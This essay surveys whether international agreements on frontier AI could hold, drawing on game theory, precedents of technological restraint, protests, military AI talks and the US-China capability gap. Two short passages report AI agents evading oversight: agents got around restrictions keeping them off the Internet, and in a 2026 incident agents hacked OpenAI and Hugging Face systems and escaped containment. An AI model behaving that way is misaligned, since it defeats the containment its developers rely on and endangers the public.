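The numerator is what a cheater gains while undiscovered, and the denominator is how much its payoff drops once retaliation begins. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, $d^6$ is about 0.53 and $d^7$ is about 0.48, so the other side must discover cheating within six periods.

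| Change to the example | Threshold | Latest discovery that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Cheating pays more (*T* = 9) | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| Joint racing is much worse (*P* = −5) | 0.20 | 15 periods |
| Governments care less about the future (*d* = 0.7) | 0.50 | 1 period |

Dasdan proves the case where discovery takes one period and a version where discovery happens by chance. With the original payoffs and *d* = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of discovery in each period would be enough. He also shows that, if a state can always secure *P* by defecting, no other scheme based on what everyone can observe sustains full restraint where this one fails.

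So the prisoner's dilemma is not enough by itself to make an agreement fail. If a period is a year, six periods is a long time to hide a large project. Pessimists therefore have to dispute the formula's assumptions, several of which are weak.

The most important is that the game continues. A state that won permanent dominance before anyone discovered its cheating would never face retaliation, so *P* would not affect its decision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how agreements could be stable, assumes that an uncontrolled race ends with one side securely dominant. If a few months' head start could secure that dominance, even quick discovery might come too late.

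The threat of retaliation also has to be believable. In the table, a cheat has the most to fear from a race worth −5 to each side. But a government that gets 0 by holding back alone would rather accept that than start such a race, and a cheat would know it. The more dangerous everyone thinks racing is, the harder it is to make the threat believable. The formula also leaves out false alarms, and permanent retaliation is a poor response to one.

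The payoffs and the time available may also change during the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret project would need less and less time to catch up. In his example, it would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. As that time shrinks, deterring a secret project takes more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost makes it unsustainable from the first day.

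Gan had no evidence for the national payoffs he used, so these dates are not forecasts. His argument that an agreement becomes harder to protect every month if it freezes models but lets computing power grow is more convincing than his numbers. But his result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In his own example, a follower that cheated from the start and overtook the paused leader would still lose the race to the final milestone once the leader resumed.

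### Different reasons for the same verdict

Some pessimists expect agreements to fail mainly because AI is so valuable. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and that nobody could persuade them to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value and there is no way to enforce a deal. He would instead deny those states chips for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully.

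By September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both thought AI development needed to slow down. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. These statements are consistent with the pessimists' argument. In a prisoner's dilemma everyone prefers joint restraint, so rivals who call for a shared slowdown while continuing to race are behaving as the model predicts. However, the statements do count against the view that companies would reject a binding limit on all of them.

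Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue mainly that China would cheat. They expect it to sign an agreement intending to break it, while American courts would hold American companies to the terms. China is behind, so it would also gain from slowing everyone down. On this view, joint restraint is not possible, so the dilemma never arises. They think verification is close to impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They also recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it, which is a good reason to doubt any formula that assumes discovered violations will be punished. Their case about China is weaker because it relies heavily on Beijing's record in trade agreements, where a violation does not risk restarting a race that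 could end in disaster for China too.

The British think tank Chatham House sees political deadlock between the two leading powers, the United States and China, as the main obstacle. The United States hosts most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are politically unworkable for both countries for now. It adds that international bodies have little power to enforce anything, that companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators, and that governments no longer agree on basic facts. It suggests that lasting governance may still emerge after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination.

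Chatham House also described global talks as at a standstill, but that has changed somewhat. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, the American Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both steps are far easier for either government than opening its training runs to inspectors, and their willingness to do that remains untested.

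### The facts in dispute

Pessimists and their critics mostly agree on the logic. They disagree about facts, and some of these concern what governments believe.

- Could a state that cheated gain a permanent advantage before others were able to respond?
- How likely is a race to end in disaster for the winner, and do the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe it?
- How long could a secret project continue before someone found it, and would that time shrink as computing power grew?
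- Would other governments retaliate once they knew?
- How many states and companies would have to hold back for an agreement to work?
- Could they get enough of what they want from AI without the systems they agreed to give up?

Dasdan also names developments that would count against his account. One is a verifiable voluntary pause on advancing AI capabilities that lasts at least 12 months and includes major developers. Another is a global cap on compute or capabilities that states enforce and nobody breaks. Neither has happened so far.

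## Why optimists think advanced AI can be governed

Optimists accept that nobody has yet paused frontier AI, but they think pessimists generalize from a few famous weapons and treat today's politics as fixed. They make three arguments. First, societies have held back valuable technologies before, often without a treaty. Second, frontier AI depends on scarce physical inputs, especially advanced chips, which governments can find and control. Third, leaders may quickly accept intrusive rules once they fear the outcome.

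### Three technologies that countries held back

The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but did not pursue. In its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger counts a case only if the decision-maker held back because of harms that would not directly affect it.

One case is geoengineering, specifically spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger estimates that it could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Before 2006, a taboo among scientists kept research down to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, funding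 agencies followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against the two experiments proposed after 2010. Large countries will not deploy the technology without evidence that it is safe, and opponents cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to run the experiments.

The trillions overstate the temptation for any one large country, whose net gain Heninger estimates at only about $10 billion a year. The restraint may also be weakening. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, find growing interest in geoengineering as the climate gets worse.

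Nuclear power is a better test, since countries gave up benefits they could have kept for themselves. American regulators kept tightening safety rules, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. To estimate the loss, AI Impacts supposes that cheaper reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. At $20 per megawatt-hour, the saving would be $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and about 2,000 deaths would be prevented.

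After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors. Closing half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion a year. Italy shut all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum. But France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors. Such restraint can also end, and the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, a campaign document, attributes the industry's current revival almost entirely to AI's demand for electricity.

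The last case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until after several vaccines were approved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the delay to the incentives of the people who approve research, who take the blame if a trial goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. The size of the loss is very uncertain. That essay puts it at many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives 100,000 to a million lives and $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The trials are becoming more common, though PharmaVoice reports that only about 30 begin each year, around 2% of infectious disease trials.

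AI Impacts says its biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows who could have captured this value. A vaccine maker that finished two months earlier would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more. If the benefits would have been spread across the public, no company or government resisted a temptation as large as the totals suggest.

### A longer list of abandoned technologies

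Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. States considered or started some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and dropped most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, and a Soviet committee canceled an early version of the Internet. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt technologies get little attention and because, in hindsight, people tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

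This is a useful correction, but it does not show how often restraint succeeds. Maas's working list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis, and no matching count of technologies that went ahead despite similar worries. Many of the motives also had little to do with danger. Cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic infighting explain many of the cases, and he finds treaties, public pressure or genuine concern about risks in only a few. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view that gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries could explain much of it.

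Maas himself is cautious about AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and brought in no revenue during that time, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weak or absent in AI.

### How much protest contributed

A researcher who had taken part in AI protests estimated how much public campaigns contributed to past restrictions. Each estimate is the chance of the restriction with protest minus the chance without it, in percentage points.

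| Restriction | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
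| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's change of position | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision to abandon its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are the researcher's personal judgments, most based on two to four hours of research per case, though they studied the crops in more depth. In an early version of the method, the researcher assumed that each restriction was certain to happen once people had protested. This exaggerated the effect, and the researcher changed the definition after a reader objected.

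The evidence for SCoPEx is mainly its timing. Harvard's advisory committee suspended a test flight in Sweden about a month after environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council published a letter against it. The timing is suggestive, but stopping one university experiment is much easier than stopping an industry. The estimates never exceed 15 points for international agreements or for decisions to give up nuclear weapons, which are the closest precedents for a halt to frontier AI.

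### How well the precedents fit AI

An obvious objection is that AI is worth far more than most of these technologies. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates a global halt, contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion stock market value of the chip designer Nvidia. The comparison is loose, since one figure is a market's size and the other a company's value, but the gap is enormous. AI developers can also keep much of what they earn. A reader commenting on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that a company can train and sell a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, far sooner than the builder of a nuclear plant.

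Optimists can reply that governments have overridden large private interests before. A 2010 German law offered nuclear operators about €73 billion in extra profits, but the government reversed the policy the next year. Scher also argues, as Dasdan does, that the winner would suffer too, but that argument only works on leaders who believe it.

The restraint was also often limited to individual countries, as France's reactors show. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger answers that industries innovate in a few places, and that when regulation crushes one of these centers, the research usually does not move abroad. Countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. He argues that it is easier to stop an invention than to stop others from copying it. This is a good answer for a technology with one center of research, but AI has strong developers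 in both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Secret programs are a harder problem. Heninger lists biological weapons as a case of restraint while acknowledging the secret Soviet program, but AI governance may be able to tolerate fewer exceptions. AI Impacts notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. AI regulation could therefore fail even if it worked as well as nuclear power regulation has.

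Optimists answer that a secret AI project would need rare experts and a lot of chips and electricity. Scher counts only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, or perhaps 100,000 people if hardware firms and other developers are included. A government might therefore struggle to recruit leading researchers unnoticed. He acknowledges that this check would weaken if AI systems did most of the research.

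### How quickly conditions could change

Even if a halt is practical, leaders have to want one. Hatz takes the years after 1945 as evidence that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most of them fail. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, gives a more successful example. Despite their deep distrust, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties. Barnett thinks leaders would probably refuse similar inspections for AI today but might agree if they saw no other way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

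A technology can provoke a strong public reaction without causing a large disaster. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, but the accident was enough to end nuclear power in Germany. Europe turned against genetically modified crops without any comparable accident. But such reactions are hard to steer. AI Impacts considers the Chernobyl disaster a strong argument for better reactor design, while much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

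There were signs of a change in 2026. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause after OpenAI's AI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the Internet. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Later that month, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described an American proposal for a permanent ban and a new federal department to police the industry. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

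These steps show that politicians are willing to discuss limits, which is much less than accepting them. The two governments' November agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions also has little substance. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Fear may also come too late for governments to restrain AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a scenario in which leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urges leaders not to wait for another warning. Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away a government's ability to restrain AI and rates four of them as reversible. Three of those four are political: companies'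 influence, states' refusal of inspections, and a lack of enforcement. Barnett rates five others as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Three degrees of optimism

MIRI's researchers think a halt to advanced AI development is feasible if leaders want it. Scher and colleagues judge that their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Political will is missing, but they expect it would follow if leaders understood the risk of human extinction. They are optimistic only about governance, since they think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They think success depends most on whether leaders believe in the danger and whether compliance can be verified through chips. But leaders might understand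 the argument and still disagree with it. Political will also wouldn't solve every technical problem. Scher says it would be hard to find small data centers or verify a ban on AI research.

Others think partial regimes are feasible now. Lamberth and Scharre are among them, and they consider clear rules, verification and a small number of necessary parties the decisive conditions. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with openness and confidence-building, and Barnett recommends that governments track chips and share information about large data centers before they decide whether to halt anything. The new US-Chinese channel is some evidence for this view, but it requires little of either side. A government could also take part in all of these measures while its companies continued toward superintelligence.

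Heninger goes furthest, arguing that ordinary regulation could be enough. He points to nuclear power in the United States, where regulators made construction so uneconomical that no plant started after 1978 was completed until 2023. (One begun in 1973 opened in 2016.) He observes that someone told of this outcome in 1978 might have expected it to take a war or a police state. He thinks AI could stall in the same way while the rest of the economy kept growing. His argument relies on a small number of leading companies, hardware that authorities can track, and public support for the rules. He also expects training methods to improve more slowly as money and talent leave the field.

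That last expectation matters because Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, regulators would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Most of Heninger's evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, and none of his three main cases involved a product that companies were already selling and improving every few months.

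## Why the rating differs for training runs, deployed products and military uses

On a third view, optimists and pessimists may both be right, because AI has no single rating. The conditions differ between the training run that produces a model, the products companies build on it, and its military uses. Much of the optimists' evidence comes from data centers, while much of the pessimists' comes from weapons.

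Lamberth and Scharre point out that the arms agreements of the industrial age restricted only particular weapons and how states used them, and did not try to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Some AI policy is similarly selective. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, proposes safety controls and outside audits for models during training and deployment. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, objects that it has no rules for autonomous weapons and is not legally binding.

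### Six conditions and three targets

No published work supplies all 18 ratings in the table below. For actors and verification, the training-run entries draw on Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the military entries draw on Lamberth and Scharre. The product entries draw on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The remaining entries are looser judgments.

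| | Large training runs | Deployed products | Military uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor concentration | Favorable: few firms can afford them | Many firms and users, but one government can act alone | Usually unfavorable: many armed forces; a few limits need only the nuclear states |
| Verifiability | Mixed: the buildings are visible, the computation inside is not | Fairly good: regulators can demand records and investigate accidents | Poor for software, better for a weapon's size or outward behavior |
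| Substitutes | Poor at the frontier, though older models can do many tasks | Often good: a safer version, or a person doing the job | Good for launch decisions, which people can make; poor where speed wins battles |
| Industry interest | Mixed: leaders have asked for shared limits while they compete | Mixed: rules cost money but can build customers' trust | Mostly unfavorable: suppliers want the contracts |
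| Military value | High: one model can serve many purposes | Low for most products | High for targeting and drones, low for automatic nuclear launch |
| Scientific consensus | Weak on catastrophic risk | Strong for crashes, weak for harms like those of social media | Strong on accidental nuclear war, weaker on autonomous targeting |

Deployed products rate best overall, even though they involve by far the most actors, because a country can regulate them whatever other countries do. For example, it can license driverless cars on its own roads. Limiting its own training runs protects a country much less, because a dangerous model trained abroad could still reach it.

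### Large training runs

Ball argues that regulators can observe frontier development fairly easily because so few firms do it, and that governments could oversee it without first greatly expanding their own capacity. Data centers are conspicuous, and Mahmood writes that Ukrainian drones recently did considerable damage to three belonging to the Russian company Yandex. But checking what the chips inside are computing is much harder. The other weak point is strategic value, which is the core of the pessimists' case.

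A rule on training also needs a definition of the runs it covers, and such definitions go out of date quickly. Many proposals apply only to models above a threshold on some characteristic. Ball notes that many thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from further training after the initial run. Developers also adjust their models almost every week. Ball would regulate the firm instead, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. That makes sense within one country, but in a treaty it would worsen the transparency trade-off, because inspectors who examine a whole firm see far more of its secrets than inspectors who count chips.

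Control is also weaker once training ends. Running a model generally takes much less computing power than training it, so Lamberth and Scharre would control compute at the training stage. Open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, and Meta's LLaMA leaked onto an Internet forum. Ball expects any ability that is expensive now to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year.

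Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable bottleneck. Rival states can match the most advanced models within months. This is a strong objection to any plan to stop existing abilities from spreading. It has less force against an agreement among the leaders not to train a more powerful model, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist. Other developers would still keep catching up to the point where the leaders stopped.

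### Deployed products

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the fullest case for governing how AI is used. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is. They expect it to transform society over decades, with people and institutions still in control. They would mainly regulate its uses, sector by sector, with some exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that harm depends on context, which a model often lacks. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarize an employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defenses where the attack arrives,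 in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures also help against attackers who never use AI.

Past cases count against the pessimists' argument about races. Companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers did in the nineteenth century, and regulators ended such races by making the companies bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license, which helped put it out of business.

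The paper argues that countries have less reason to race over AI products, because accidents with these products mostly hurt the country that allowed them. It compares them to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. The superpowers raced to build bombs, but no equivalent race developed over reactors, and local fear of accidents held the industry back in many countries. The comparison is convincing for accidents but less so for fraud or cyberattacks, where the victims may live far from the country with the lax rules.

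Regulators already have legal powers over deployed products and experience using them. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that American agencies were applying existing rules to predictive software in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. The European Union went further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most such uses.

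Narayanan and Kapoor support regulation but doubt the value of labeling whole fields as high-risk. An insurer might use AI to decide claims or just to read scanned forms, and these two uses differ more in risk than whole industries do. The act also puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use, and identifies them partly by how much compute was used to train them.

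Legal authority does not guarantee good results. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name social media as a failure, because regulators were slow to act and researchers still dispute what harm its algorithms cause, whereas harm from car crashes is fairly easy to trace to the product. They also admit that their preferred policy, making society more resilient, requires many agencies to work together, which the American federal government is not good at. RAND supports the general approach, arguing that a durable national strategy depends less on how developers make models than on how people deploy them.

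The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that human control is enough without alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The speed of adoption matters most for the rating. If companies adopted AI in important jobs faster than regulators could investigate accidents, regulators would lose much of their advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this speed is important to watch. Ball accepts rules on use but considers them insufficient, partly because only the developer can do certain work, such as checking a model's training data for security vulnerabilities.

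### Narrow limits on military AI

Lamberth and Scharre reject a general ban on military AI as unworkable but think states could prohibit some applications. Simple rules are easier to keep in wartime, so a good limit should cover all of a small category. For example, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, but does not ban other lasers.

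It is easier to judge a laser's purpose than to judge what a piece of software will do. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest regulating what outsiders can see. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Navies could also agree on how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, in an agreement modeled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

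The drone ban would be much easier to verify than a ban on clever software, but it would take away far more military capability, and armies in Ukraine now use armed drones every day. The shipping rules would require militaries to give up very little, but a software update could change a ship's behavior overnight. Monitoring devices might detect the update, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine improvement on the eve of a conflict could then look like a violation.

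### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, have gone on for more than a decade. In November 2026 the parties to the convention that contains the blinding-laser ban met in Geneva. Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

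Løvold (2026) writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* reports that a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol early in the week. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while activists quoted by ABC News blamed the United States as well. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged it fell short of the binding deal the secretary-general had wanted.

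The proposal had wide support, as indicated by a headline from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But Russia and the United States, two major military powers that are developing such weapons, did not consent. Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as happened with land mines, though both countries would probably stay out.

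A limit on a military use of AI may still fail even if it is narrow. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced a ban on blinding lasers, but those lasers gave armies little that they could not get in other ways. Autonomous weapons could keep working when the enemy jams a drone's radio link, and a country that gave them up would have to trust that its rivals' drones were not running the software it had renounced.

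### Human control of nuclear launch and targeting

Rivals' interests are closer on nuclear launch. No government gains from a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake, and leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision for themselves. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review included a statement on human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's 2026 understanding with Donald Trump, reached in Shenzhen, covers military decisions more broadly but in vaguer terms.

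None of these commitments comes with inspections, and Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe the role of AI in another country's nuclear command. The commitments therefore depend largely on each government's own caution. That may be enough most of the time, but a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that would respond automatically, and its rivals could not be sure whether it had built one.

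Outside pressure has had little visible effect on this question. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that on December 4 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A rule that covers only the final decision would still allow a president to make that decision with only a few minutes to respond to an AI-produced warning, and perhaps no independent way to check it.

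The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, raised the same problem with conventional weapons. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although several people could have reviewed different targets at the same time.

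One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The cause is still in dispute, but the case shows that a promise of human involvement guarantees little, because people can approve every target and still rely on bad information they have no time to check.

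### Civilian models in military hands

Maven also challenges the idea of governing each target separately, because it reportedly ran Claude, the general-purpose model that Anthropic sells to businesses and the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the school strike. If the developer did not know, a foreign inspector would have little chance of finding out.

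Developers have even less control over open-weight models. Ball notes that they often cannot monitor how people use these models, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little compute. A country might therefore regulate every civilian product well and still face a rival army using the same kind of model. The case for product regulation does not extend to military uses. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military purposes.

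Some limits on use can work without any limit on training. A government can keep AI out of its launch procedures however capable the models become, and a city can withdraw a taxi company's license. Limits on use are weakest when the regulator has no power over the user and the model provides the dangerous ability, as it might for a foreign army or for criminals planning a cyberattack. In those cases, a rule on training might be the last one a government could enforce.

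Even if developers stopped all new frontier training runs, armies would still have every existing model and enough computing power to run many of them. A limit on training would also affect hospitals and software companies that had done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan object to such restrictions partly because they fall on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and because defenders need capable models to find weaknesses in their own systems. *Mapping AI Policy* likewise notes that restricting offensive abilities may weaken useful ones.

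Lamberth and Scharre propose rules on training that stop well short of a ban. They would require American companies to report large training runs to the government and protect the resulting models from theft, and would place export controls on some trained models. These rules would help a government know what models exist and slow their spread, but would not stop its own armed forces from using them. Preventing that use would still require a separate promise.

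Some dangers may also appear before there is any product to regulate. Mahmood describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and effectively escaped containment. Rules for customers would do little about a model that caused damage while its developer was still testing it. Ball's proposal to regulate the whole firm would cover testing too.

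Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two approaches can work against each other. Publishing model weights would help defenders and reduce the power of a few companies if AI develops as they expect, but it could also help bring about a superintelligence that nobody can control. They consider that danger speculative and would cautiously encourage open models, but are ready to change course.

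## How many states must agree, and what military advantage they would give up

A limit on frontier training might need the consent of only two governments, the United States and China. It would then rate well on actor concentration, about as well as the Cold War missile treaties, which benefited from having so few parties. But these two governments also have the most to gain from military AI, and needing only two parties to agree helps little if both want to keep it.

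### Companies and countries at the frontier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models at the end of 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About a week after that report, Epoch judged that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). All three companies are American, although Epoch's data also list Britain as a home of Google DeepMind.

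China has dozens of developers and no clear leader. Besides DeepSeek and Moonshot, Gul lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others that maintain their own models. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul considers the number of developers a strength, because China would stay in the race even if one or two companies failed. Under a treaty, China would still be a single signatory, but Beijing would have more companies to supervise, and foreign governments would find it harder to know which ones to watch.

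Emery-Xu and colleagues see an opportunity in companies leading the field, because firms must obey domestic law in a way that states do not. They add that governments may try to catch up once they see how powerful the technology is.

### How the count grows when followers catch up

Estimates of how far followers trail leaders vary with the method. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models, which mostly come from China, it measured an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. On cybersecurity tests, Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months.

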